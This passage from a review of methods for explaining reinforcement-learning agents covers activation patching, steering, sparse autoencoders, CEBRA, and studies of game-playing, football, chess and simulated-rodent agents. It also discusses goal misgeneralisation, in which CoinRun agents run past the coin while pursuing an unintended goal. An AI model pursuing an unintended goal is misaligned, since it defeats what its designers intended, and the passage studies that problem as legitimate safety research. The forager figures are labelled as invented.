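where $f$ is the network, $M$ is a measure of its output, and $\tilde h_S$ are the replacement values. Say the agent turns left with probability 0.8 when the old patch lies to the left, and with probability 0.1 in a matching run where it lies to the right. The researcher repeats the first run but copies in the activations of a few units from the second. If the probability falls to 0.3, the effect is 0.5, which is 71% of the difference between the runs.

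Removing a group of units tests whether the behaviour needs them, and replacing everything outside the group tests whether the group is enough to produce it. The groups researchers identify rarely pass both tests cleanly and, according to Barez and colleagues, typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning by Heimersheim and Nanda that patching gives evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up, not a complete account of the algorithm. The patching result can change with the choice of runs and of $M$.

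Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations: $h' = h + \alpha v$. For the forager, $v$ could be the average activations before the agent returns to a patch minus the average before it explores, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the hypothesis is right, a positive $\alpha$ should make returns more common. Researchers have redirected a maze agent in a similar way, by editing channels that track a piece of cheese.

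### Two studies of small control networks

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, borrowed the idea of deliberate damage from neuroscience. They trained agents to swing a pendulum upright, swing up a pole attached to a moving cart, and balance a pole that already stands on a cart. Each policy network had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. They set blocks of neighbouring units to zero, covering 5% to 90% of a layer, and shifted each block along the layer ten units at a time.

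Removing 30% of the first layer usually hurt performance on both swing-up tasks but did not affect balancing. Damaging the second layer hurt performance on the two cart tasks much more than on the pendulum task. Some damage made no difference, and some increased the reward. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. This is a lot to infer from one agent design on three tasks, as they partly acknowledge. Balancing may simply need fewer first-layer units.

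Meyes and colleagues also correlated each unit's activation with the agent's actions. In the cart swing-up task, removing units 100 to 119 made the agent fail, and the remaining units became more strongly correlated with its actions. They took strong correlations to be a sign of failure. But removing another block of units also caused failure and left only weak correlations, and in the pendulum task strong correlations went with higher rewards. They adjusted the hypothesis for each of the three tasks, so it gives little basis for predicting what would happen in a fourth.

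Their UMAP plots are more informative. The healthy agent's activations followed one path during the swing-up, jumped to another as the agent steadied the pole, and then alternated between two paths while it balanced the pole. In a damaged agent that kept dropping the pole, the two balancing paths never appeared. The plots link activity to stages of behaviour, but an agent that drops its pole also receives different inputs, so some of the difference in activations may result from the failure. Meyes and colleagues also suggest that the same state can produce different activations depending on when it occurs. The network they describe has no memory, so identical inputs must produce identical activations. Small differences in the input, such as which way the pole is falling, are a more likely explanation.

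In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) looked for weaknesses in an undamaged policy. Their task was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. If it lacks the energy to drive straight up, it must first roll up the left-hand hill. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the top.

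The researchers ran the policy from 100 starting states and recorded the 64 units of its last hidden layer. PCA showed that 13 components accounted for about 99.9% of the variance, so they used PaCMAP, a relative of UMAP, to reduce the activations to 13 dimensions. A clustering algorithm then cut each path through this space wherever the path changed direction quickly, and grouped similar pieces. It found 42 groups, compared with 17 without the reduction.

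Remman and Lekkas then examined starting states where the car has only just enough energy to reach the top directly, or slightly too little. In one run the car accelerated right, as in runs that went straight up, but then turned back. In another it delayed its climb. They concluded that the policy had not learned the environment correctly around these states, and tested alternatives by overriding its first actions. Forcing one step to the left in the first run raised the total reward from 17 to 22, and forcing three steps to the right in the second raised it from 37 to 41.

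The car arrived five steps sooner from one starting state and four steps sooner from the other, which shows that the policy's opening actions in those states were poor. Remman and Lekkas changed the actions but not the activations, so the result doesn't show that a misreading inside the network caused the poor actions. They also concede that someone who knew the task could have found the problem by watching the car.

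### From blocks of units to features of robot policies

The blocks that Meyes and colleagues removed were arbitrary, because the order of units within such a layer has no meaning. Sparse autoencoders give researchers less arbitrary targets, and several groups now apply them to much larger policies. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains an autoencoder with 2,048 features, at most 64 of which can be active at once, on activations from 500 robot runs. The aim is to find features whose activity correlates with success or failure.

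Newer work also checks the labels that people give to features. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how precisely each feature of a puzzle-playing agent matches a human-defined concept, such as the shape the agent selects. If a feature is active at 50 decisions and the agent selects a square in 45 of them, its precision for "square" is 0.9. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) scores features against events in the robot's recorded behaviour. The researchers identify these events without using the autoencoder, which guards against inventing a label to fit whatever a feature responds to. The same paper warns that a robot policy's features may not separate cleanly into meaningful concepts.

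### Predicting and changing behaviour

For the forager, internal analysis might suggest that the network stores the position of the last patch and that the agent uses it to turn back when hungry. Behavioural data could have suggested this too, but the internal version gives sharper predictions about new situations. If the agent uses the stored position and ignores the terrain, it should walk to the right spot even after all the landmarks have changed. The internal version also identifies which activations to edit if going back to the last patch becomes a problem.

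Evidence that looking inside the network first works better in practice is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which AI agents with tools for reading a language model's activations were no better at predicting what the model would do in altered situations than agents that had only transcripts. Finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it, and an edit that works in one model may fail in another. Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that the measures these methods produce often have limited predictive power, and that nobody has a set of known correct explanations to score them against.

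*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining one step of inference at a time is not enough for language-model agents, whose failures may develop over a long series of tool calls. The paper did not test any method for tracing computations, and its objection is weaker for a recurrent forager, whose hidden state carries information from earlier steps. But even with a forager, researchers need the trajectory as well as the activations to find out when the agent first went wrong.

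## The case for analysing behaviour and activations together

Two moments in a run almost never produce the same 512 activations, and most of the differences have nothing to do with the choice a researcher wants to explain. Researchers can find the relevant differences by comparing activations when the forager returns to an old patch with activations when it explores. Behaviour is a better criterion here than PCA, which ranks directions by variance, because a direction that accounts for only 1% of the variance could determine whether the forager turns back.

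Activations help when several explanations fit the same behaviour. Suppose the forager usually returns to a patch about 300 steps after leaving it. It may be responding to hunger, or it may have learned how long a patch takes to refill. Hunger and the time since leaving the patch rise together in ordinary runs, so a regression on the agent's choices can't separate them. But the network may represent them along different directions of its hidden state, and if it does, a researcher can change one without changing the other.

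Testing the agent in a new environment can sometimes distinguish between the explanations with less effort. The researcher could feed the agent on its way, which would end its hunger without refilling the patch. Joint analysis is more useful when behavioural tests can't easily separate the explanations.

### From two records to a causal test

The studies described below each carry out some of the following steps.

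1. Log both records on one clock. Each row of activations needs the time step of the observation that produced it and of the action that followed. With an error of one step, activations that reflect the result of an action can seem to predict it.
2. Segment the behaviour into pieces such as "explores", "returns" and "eats", using a rule that doesn't depend on activations.
3. Write down rival hypotheses. For the forager, these could be "it returns when hungry" and "it returns when the patch should have refilled".
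4. Look for the variable that each hypothesis needs. The first needs a signal for the time since the last meal, and the second needs one for the time since the agent left the patch.
5. Change each signal while the network runs.
6. Measure the change in a behavioural statistic chosen beforehand.
7. Repeat the test on unseen runs, and ideally on agents trained from other random starting weights.

If $B$ is the chosen statistic, the effect of the intervention is

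$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[B \mid \text{activations changed}] - \mathbb{E}[B \mid \text{activations unchanged}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over runs. Let $B$ be 1 if the forager gets back to the old patch within 400 steps of leaving it, and 0 otherwise. The table shows invented results for 100 runs in each condition. The last column records how often the agent ate when food was next to it.

| Direction removed from the hidden state | Runs with a return | Δ | Ate adjacent food |
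|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – | 98% |
| Time since last meal | 35 | −0.25 | 97% |
| Time since leaving the patch | 58 | −0.02 | 98% |
| Random direction, equally large edit | 57 | −0.03 | 98% |

Removing the hunger signal lowers the return rate by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 38 points if the runs are independent. The random direction tests whether any edit of this size would have had the same effect, and the eating column shows whether the agent can still act normally. These results favour the hunger hypothesis, but they don't rule out a smaller role for the other signal, because the interval for its effect runs from about a 16-point decrease to a 12-point increase.

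### Joining the two records

Researchers have three main ways to connect behaviour with activations. They can label moments by what the agent or its surroundings are doing, then train decoders to predict these labels from the activations. They can also cluster the activations first and then examine what the agent does in each cluster, as Remman and Lekkas did with their Mountain Car policy. Finally, they can fit one model to both behaviour and activations.

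Activation clusters can reveal things nobody thought to label, but they may reflect something irrelevant to the agent's choices, such as the scenery in view. Fitting one model to both behaviour and activations is a compromise that uses behaviour to guide the search for structure in the activations.

Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, developed a method of this last kind called CEBRA. It trains a neural network, the encoder, to turn the neural activity at each moment into a point in a space with few dimensions. Training relies on comparisons between moments. Each comparison uses a reference moment $x$, a "positive" moment $y_+$ that resembles it in behaviour, and several "negative" moments $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for contrast. For a rat on a track, the positive could be another moment when the rat was in nearly the same place.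 The encoder $f$ learns to put the reference close to the positive and far from the negatives by minimising the average of

$$-\psi(x, y_+) + \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\psi(x, y_i)}, \qquad \psi(x, y) = \frac{\phi(f(x), f(y))}{\tau}$$

where $\phi$ measures how similar two points are and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. If $\psi$ is 2 for the positive and 0 for each of two negatives, the loss is −2 + log 2, or about −1.31. If $\psi$ were 0 for all three, the loss would be 0.69.

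Behaviour affects the result only through the choice of pairs. The encoder takes only neural activity as input, so researchers can apply it to new recordings without behavioural labels. They can also choose positive pairs by closeness in time instead of behaviour, or by both.

Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA on recordings from rats running along a 1.6-metre track. The recordings came from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation. They trained CEBRA with position and direction of travel as labels, then decoded position from the resulting points. The median error was 5.8 cm, compared with 44.7 cm when they shuffled the labels so that these no longer matched the recordings. They also compared hypotheses by training with different labels. Position and direction together gave a lower loss than either alone, which suggests that the recorded neurons carry information about both.

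A tidy plot from CEBRA is weaker evidence than these numbers, because when researchers choose pairs by position, the encoder is trained to arrange moments by position. The version that used only time is more convincing, because it produced a similar loop-shaped plot without position labels. Even this version isn't fully independent of position, since a running rat is usually near where it was a moment ago.

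CEBRA also accounted for 88% of the variance in a monkey's hand position on withheld trials, using recordings made as it moved its hand in eight directions, compared with 74% for a linear regression on all the neurons. An artificial agent's hidden states could be analysed in the same way. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still don't fully understand how such low-dimensional spaces relate to the computations of neurons. CEBRA can suggest which variable to intervene on, but it doesn't perform the intervention.

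### Capture the flag

Several DeepMind studies of game-playing agents combined behavioural counts with decoding of the agents' activations. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams spend five minutes trying to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the map changes every game. Each agent sees only the pixels of its own view. Its network has two recurrent parts, one that updates at every step and one that updates more slowly.

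To study behaviour, Jaderberg and colleagues cut games into two-second pieces and described each piece by features such as the agent's distance from the bases and which players it could see. One model compressed these descriptions, and another sorted them into 32 clusters. Many clusters matched recognisable tactics, such as defending the home base, following a teammate, or waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. Only agents with the slower recurrent part used the waiting tactic. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.

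To study activations, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied them to the past, present and future, which gave 200 features. They trained a logistic decoder to predict each feature from the agent's hidden state, using 4.5 million game situations. Each decoder's score was the probability that it ranked a random "yes" moment above a random "no" moment, so 50% is chance. The decoder for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for a simpler agent trained by playing against itself.

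Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent has "knowledge" of a feature if the decoder works well. This is a broad use of the word, since the agent may never use the information. Their finding that one unit was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag would be easier to test. Early in training, after 45,000 games, this information was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games a single unit represented it. A researcher could silence that unit and count how often the agent still supports a teammate who has the flag.

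Jaderberg and colleagues' agents succeeded in 80% of their attempts to tag an opponent, compared with 48% for human players. When the researchers intervened on the agents' actions to reduce their accuracy to roughly the human level, without retraining them, the agents still won more often than humans did. Better aim therefore can't fully explain the agents' success. It would have been difficult to reach this conclusion by decoding activations.

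### Humanoid football

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained simulated humanoids to play two against two. Each body has 56 controllable degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). Liu and colleagues measured passes, recoveries from falls and several signs of teamwork. One sign, "division of labour", is the share of time steps in which exactly one of a team's players is within two metres of the ball. It fell at first, as both players learned to chase the ball, but later rose above 0.85. By the end of training, 6% of touches were passes, and about 40% of those passes travelled more than ten metres.

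They also measured how much each object influenced a player's actions. They moved the ball or another player to a random place in a game situation and calculated how much the player's action probabilities changed. In a separate five-second test, they placed a teammate on one wing and recorded whether the player with the ball kicked it towards that side.

| Measure | First hours of training | End of training |
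|---|---|---|
| Influence of the ball compared with the teammate | 40 times greater | Less than 5 times greater |
| Influence of the ball compared with either opponent | 700 times greater | 10 times greater |
| Kicks towards the teammate's wing | Below 50% | 60% |

The players had started to take others into account, although a score of 60% shows only a modest preference for the teammate's side. Moving objects while keeping everything else the same also provides causal evidence that simple counts do not. But the intervention changes what the player observes, so it can't show which activations produced the response. Liu and colleagues measured the influence of objects only on the first step of a game, with the network's memory in a random state, so the result describes immediate reactions and leaves out anything the player remembered from earlier in the match.

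For the internal analysis, Liu and colleagues trained linear decoders on the hidden state and compared them with decoders trained on the player's last five observations. The hidden state was better for decoding whether the player was closest to the ball and whether it was shooting. The two were equally good for decoding whether the player itself was on the ground, but the observations were better for decoding whether its teammate had fallen. They suggest that a fallen teammate may matter less for the player's behaviour. Their method could test this by changing only the teammate's posture and measuring whether the player's action probabilities change.

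Liu and colleagues also found that future events in the game were easier to decode from the hidden states of stronger players. This held across five players from one population and across the best players from four training schemes. Prediction may help an agent play well, but stronger players also stay on their feet and keep the ball more reliably, which could make their games easier to predict.

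### AlphaZero's chess knowledge

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tracked AlphaZero's behaviour and activations throughout training. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and produces probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. A search program normally uses both outputs to look further ahead, but the researchers concentrated on the network itself, using copies saved at many points during a million training steps.

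One behavioural statistic was the entropy of the network's first move as White. The untrained network gave the 20 legal first moves about equal probability, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. Training reduced this to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three separate runs. In recorded human games, the entropy instead rose over time, from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

Separate training runs could also lead to different habits. Against the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four trained networks chose the Berlin Defence with about 90% probability. The other two chose it less than 8% of the time and preferred a pawn move. In chess theory, the two replies are about equally good, so neither preference indicates weaker play.

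To find out what the network represented, McGrath and colleagues used concepts that a program can calculate from a position. Some, such as scores for king safety and threats, came from the chess engine Stockfish 8, and they wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they trained linear decoders on all 20 layers of the saved networks, usually with 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 others for testing. As controls, they decoded the same concepts directly from the input and tried to decode random numbers. From 64,000 training steps onwards, decoders for layers about halfway through the network accounted for more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score.

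The two kinds of evidence show a similar pattern over time:

- Material, which is the value of the pieces on the board, began to predict the network's own evaluations at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to do so at about 32,000.
- Many concepts also became easier to decode from the activations at around 32,000 steps.
- Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network quickly adopted standard opening moves.

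The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik also compared games between saved versions, before seeing the other results. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in understanding king safety. His independent judgement makes the pattern more credible. But many aspects of AlphaZero's play improved during this period, so the timing doesn't show that a better representation of king safety caused better moves.

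The decoders' mistakes were informative too. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the decoder favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. They attribute this to AlphaZero's network already taking the capture into account, whereas Stockfish leaves it to a later search. This was the first combination of concept, layer and saved network they tried, so they didn't select the example from several attempts.

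*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero, searched the system's internal activations for chess concepts that people might not have labelled. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent, and then asked four leading grandmasters to study positions that illustrated the concepts. Teaching another agent is a useful behavioural check because a concept must be more than a pattern in a plot to pass it, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero itself relies on the concept when it chooses a move.

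### A virtual rodent

Merel and colleagues went further than the game studies by changing activations and observing the effect on behaviour. They built a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom, using measurements of laboratory rats. It receives images from a camera on its head and information about its own posture and movement. A single network had to learn four tasks:

- run along a corridor and jump over gaps
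- collect blue orbs in a maze
- climb out of a hilly bowl
- touch an orb with a forepaw, then touch it again 800 milliseconds later, with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds either way

The network received no signal to identify the task, so it had to work this out from what it saw.

The network has two main parts. A recurrent "core" learns to predict future reward. A recurrent "policy", with one to three layers depending on the version, receives the core's output and sensory information and chooses the movements.

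Merel and colleagues first used the 25 logged trials per task to map the rat's behaviour. They described each moment with 60 features of posture and movement, plotted the moments with t-SNE, and labelled the resulting clusters by hand, with labels such as running, jumping, rearing, climbing and spinning. The rat galloped at four to five strides per second, as real rats do. Features of movement that vary 5 to 25 times per second looked similar across tasks, while slower ones differed more. This suggests that the rat reused the same basic movements but combined them differently for each task.

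The activations showed a related division, with core units typically changing over one to ten seconds and policy units over less than a second. To relate these units to behaviour, Merel and colleagues sorted moments into 50 behavioural clusters and averaged the activations in each. They then used centred kernel alignment to test whether clusters with similar movements also had similar activations. The policy layers matched fast movements more closely than the core did, while the core matched slow movements better than fast ones. Activity differed clearly between tasks in the core and overlapped more in the policy layers. Even the policy layer closest to the output didn't strongly represent the forces that moved the joints.

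These results led to the hypothesis that the core represents the task and the current goal, while the policy layers produce the movements. Merel and colleagues tested this hypothesis in the task with two timed touches, using two separately trained networks. They ranked units by how much their activity changed during a characteristic movement, such as a spinning jump, and then fixed groups of these units at their average values.

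Fixing 64 units in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. After a similar intervention on the core, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. At several levels of damage, silencing core units reduced task success less than silencing policy units did.

Merel and colleagues also tried to trigger movements. They recorded the average activity of a layer during a behaviour and wrote it into the network at another time. This sometimes produced extra spins, but the result depended on the rat's posture and what it was already doing. The method worked more reliably in layers closer to the output. Stimulating the core rarely caused a spin, but it occasionally caused dashes similar to the way the rat searched for orbs in the maze.

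The interventions support the hypothesis, with some caveats. The researchers disabled half of the final layer's 128 units, and disabling a random half might also ruin a difficult jump. A comparison with random units would show whether their selection mattered. Layers near the output also affect movement more directly, whatever they represent. The missed orbs are therefore better evidence than the size of the drop in success, because damaging the core changed where the rat went but left the jump itself intact.

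The division between core and policy was also partly known in advance, because Merel and colleagues trained the core to predict reward and the policy layers to choose actions. They consider this an advantage, because they could check whether methods from neuroscience recovered the roles they had built into the network. The study is therefore a good test of the methods, but the broad division of labour was not a new discovery about the agent.

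### Circular analysis

Joint analysis gives researchers many opportunities to find a link by chance. Suppose all 512 units of a forager contained pure noise, and a researcher correlated each with whether the agent returned at 40 independent moments. The strongest correlation would typically be about 0.5 or −0.5. If the researcher selected this unit and used the same 40 moments to show that it "tracks returning", the result would look impressive, but the expected correlation in new runs would be zero. Kriegeskorte and colleagues drew neuroscientists' attention to this problem in 2009 under the name "circular analysis", also known as double dipping.

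The problem can arise without any search for a strong correlation. Merel and colleagues report that the final policy layer has similar sequences of activity when the virtual rat runs in different tasks. But they identified running by marking a region in the principal components of that same layer's activity, then analysed the surrounding 200 milliseconds. This selection guaranteed some similarity between tasks. It doesn't explain the entire result, because the full sequence covers more units and more time than the selection did. Identifying running from the rat's joint angles would have avoided the problem.

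The usual solution is to select a link using some of the runs and test it on the others, keeping each run whole, as for the regression of choices. Jaderberg and colleagues kept whole games separate when they tested their decoders. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions but split the rest at random, so two positions from one game could end up on different sides of the split. The effect was probably small, because they drew about 160,000 positions from 100,000 games for a typical concept, or fewer than two per game on average.

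Testing on withheld data protects against chance findings but not against confounding. If hunger and time since leaving the patch rise together in every run, a decoder for one will also appear to work for the other in new runs. McGrath and colleagues note that testing their own decoders on withheld positions can establish that a link carries over to new positions, but not whether the network represents the concept itself or something that accompanies it.

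An intervention can separate the two, although McGrath and colleagues explain why this is difficult in chess. Suppose a queen is pinned, so moving it would expose its own king to check. Moving the queen out of danger then also changes whether the king is in check. Researchers could edit the activations instead of the position, but the edit might put the network into a state it never reaches in a real game, and its next move might then be poor evidence of how it normally plays. Small edits help, as do controls such as the random direction in the forager example.

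Interventions can also become circular. A researcher who tries 20 edits and measures ten behavioural statistics after each has 200 chances to find an effect. Even if none of the edits has an effect, about ten of the results will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Choosing one statistic beforehand reduces the 200 chances to 20, and repeating the most successful edit on new runs tests whether its effect was real.

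## Can behavioural statistics alone show why an agent acts?

One reason to study activations is the claim that behavioural statistics alone can't explain why an agent acts. Critics of a purely behavioural approach argue that different goals can produce the same behaviour, that averages can hide separate habits, and that correlated influences are hard to tell apart. Its supporters answer each objection, usually by proposing changes to the agent's environment.

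### Different goals, identical behaviour

Two agents could run through the levels of a video game from left to right for different reasons, one seeking a coin and the other just moving right. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every recorded level, both agents would jump over the same obstacles, take the same time and collect the same number of coins. Every rate, entropy, regression and cluster computed from their behaviour would then be the same.

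More recordings of this kind don't help. By Bayes' rule, each run multiplies the odds that an unknown agent is the coin-seeker by

$$\frac{P(\text{run} \mid \text{seeks coin})}{P(\text{run} \mid \text{moves right})}$$

Both hypotheses give every run the same probability, so the ratio is 1, and a million runs leave the odds where they started.

Now suppose a researcher runs the unknown agent on 40 new levels and moves the coin in half of them. A coin-seeker would collect 95% of the moved coins, and an agent that only moves right would collect 55% by accident. The 20 levels with the coin at the end are still uninformative. In the other 20, each collected coin multiplies the odds that the agent seeks coins by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and each missed coin divides them by 9. If the agent collects 19 of the 20 moved coins, the odds rise by a factor of about 3,600.

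Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity "experimental unidentifiability" because it comes from a poor choice of experiment. They distinguish it from ambiguity about how to write a reward down, which they consider superficial because it makes no difference to behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

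They also prove that an observer who can choose how actions change the environment can completely remove the experimental kind, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. This is a strong result for the behavioural approach, but the proof assumes the agent behaves optimally in every environment.

### CoinRun

The coin example comes from a real experiment with CoinRun, a game in which the player must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains competent in new situations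 but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably.

The agent could have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right, because the coin had always been next to a wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, so the true rate of stopping there is probably below 3%.

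The agent's "critic", the part of the network that estimates future reward to guide training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have wrongly expected the agent to stay at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agents went for the gem 89% of the time. Their training had never required them to choose between colour and shape.

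Later work shows that even a test with moved coins needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it seeks coins. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one example, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

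A better baseline would be an agent that has the same skills but can't see the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss the coin. Their trained agent missed it less often, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested their company's own method, in which a person chooses between two candidate goals. It raised the collection rate to 71.70%, though this result is hard to check because the method is proprietary. Their agent turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored, but still missed more than a quarter of the coins overall. The collection rate therefore reflects an agent's skill as well as its goal.

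Other researchers have tested how much variety in training prevents the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect coins anywhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid environments and varied the share of "distinguishing" levels, in which an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly on the intended one. With standard training, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two environments and about 1% in the third.

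Their theory explains why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. If total reward per level lies between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 per level on average. Training can easily stop that close to the optimum, and a researcher who looks only at average reward could overlook the problem for the same reason.

### Averages that hide separate habits

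Suppose two foragers each have ten chances per episode to revisit an old patch. One takes each chance with probability 0.5. The other takes all ten chances in half its episodes and none in the rest. Both have a revisit rate of 0.5, but their behaviour requires different explanations. For the second forager, a researcher should look for whatever determines, at the start of an episode, whether it will revisit the patch.

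Counting revisits per episode quickly distinguishes the two foragers. Both average 5, but the variance is 2.5 for the steady forager and 25 for the all-or-nothing one. The steady forager makes 0 or 10 revisits in only about one episode in 500.

The number of revisits distinguishes the two foragers only because each episode offers several chances to revisit. If there were one chance per episode and the all-or-nothing forager's habit varied at random, both foragers would produce the same record of revisits. The researcher would then need another variable that correlates with the habit, such as whether the agent started near water.

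In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) give a real example of a misleadingly good average. Their agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal, collecting fuel and avoiding an adversary on the way. They trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict the agent's current strategy. One question was whether the agent was closer to the goal than to a particular piece of fuel.

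The tree was right 78.36% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, which gives every strategy equal weight however rare, was only 43.62%, so it explained the common strategies much better than some of the rarer ones. The researchers also defined the strategies in advance from events they considered important, so the tree could not discover any they had not listed.

An average also depends on which situations it covers. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. It succeeded in 96.5% of tests with the reward in the south. When they moved the reward around the room, its success rate was 98.6% in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. An even mix of the four areas would give an average of about 61%.

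Researchers can answer this objection by breaking averages down, which works well when they know which breakdown to use. Déletang and colleagues suggest starting with a few rough groups of situations and subdividing the groups where the agent does badly.

### Correlated influences

A regression can predict an agent's choices well and still give unreliable coefficients. When two influences rise together, as the forager's hunger and the time since it left the patch do, many different combinations of their coefficients fit the data almost equally well. In ordinary linear regression, the variance of the coefficient for predictor $j$ is

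$$\text{Var}(\hat b_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)\,s_j^2} \times \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $n$ the number of cases and $s_j^2$ the variance of the predictor. $R_j^2$ is the share of the predictor's variance that the other predictors can account for. The factor $1/(1-R_j^2)$ is called the variance inflation factor.

If the other predictors account for 75% of the variance in hunger, the variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it doubles. Suppose the coefficient for hunger is 0.8 and its standard error would be 0.2 without the correlation. The 95% confidence interval would run from 0.41 to 1.19. With the correlation, it runs from 0.02 to 1.58, so hunger could have almost no influence or a very strong one. The formula is only a rough guide for logistic regression, but the same problem occurs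 there. The problem also affects the regression on a maze agent's choices in a later section, where different measures of distance are correlated.

Collecting four times as much data would make up for a variance inflation factor of 4. At $R^2 = 0.99$ the factor is 100, and if two predictors always change together, no amount of data can separate their effects. Randomising one of them is usually more practical than collecting more data.

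Déletang and colleagues demonstrated this in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. The type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the pill's position. They trained one agent only on these two matching combinations and another on all four combinations of floor and pill. They then moved the pill at random, without changing the floor, and used the formula

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{do}(\text{pill left})) = \sum_{f} P(\text{left} \mid f, \text{pill left})\,P(f)$$

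where $f$ is the type of floor and "do" means that the researcher sets the pill's position. The formula needs data for both floors with the pill on the left, and random placement supplies them. The researchers varied the floor in the same way.

| Measure, estimated from 1,000 runs | Trained on two combinations | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left, floor matching | 99.6% | 99.6% |
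| Goes left when researchers put the pill on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes to the end that matches the floor when researchers set the floor | 98.7–99.6% | 49.7–51.5% |

The two agents' behaviour looks the same until someone moves the pill. The agent trained on two combinations follows the floor and finds the pill at a rate close to chance, while the other agent follows the pill.

### Experiments on the environment

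The strongest argument for the behavioural approach is that it also allows causal experiments, without examining the network's internals. Moving a pill in the environment is as much an intervention as silencing a unit in the network. Such experiments can even show where an agent stores information.

Déletang and colleagues tested two agents in a corridor where a tile at the start indicated which way to turn at the end. One agent's network had recurrent memory and the other's didn't, but both turned the right way in at least 97% of runs. The agent without memory walked along the left or right wall depending on the tile, so its position indicated which way to turn. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall partway along, the agent with memory still turned correctly in 99.6% of runs. The agent without memory did so in 10.7% of runs after one type of tile and 0.4% after the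 other.

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated predators and prey and mapped an agent's responses over a whole area. A predator gains 1 point for touching prey, the prey loses 1, and moving carries a small energy penalty. The prey form groups even though nothing in the reward encourages them to stay together.

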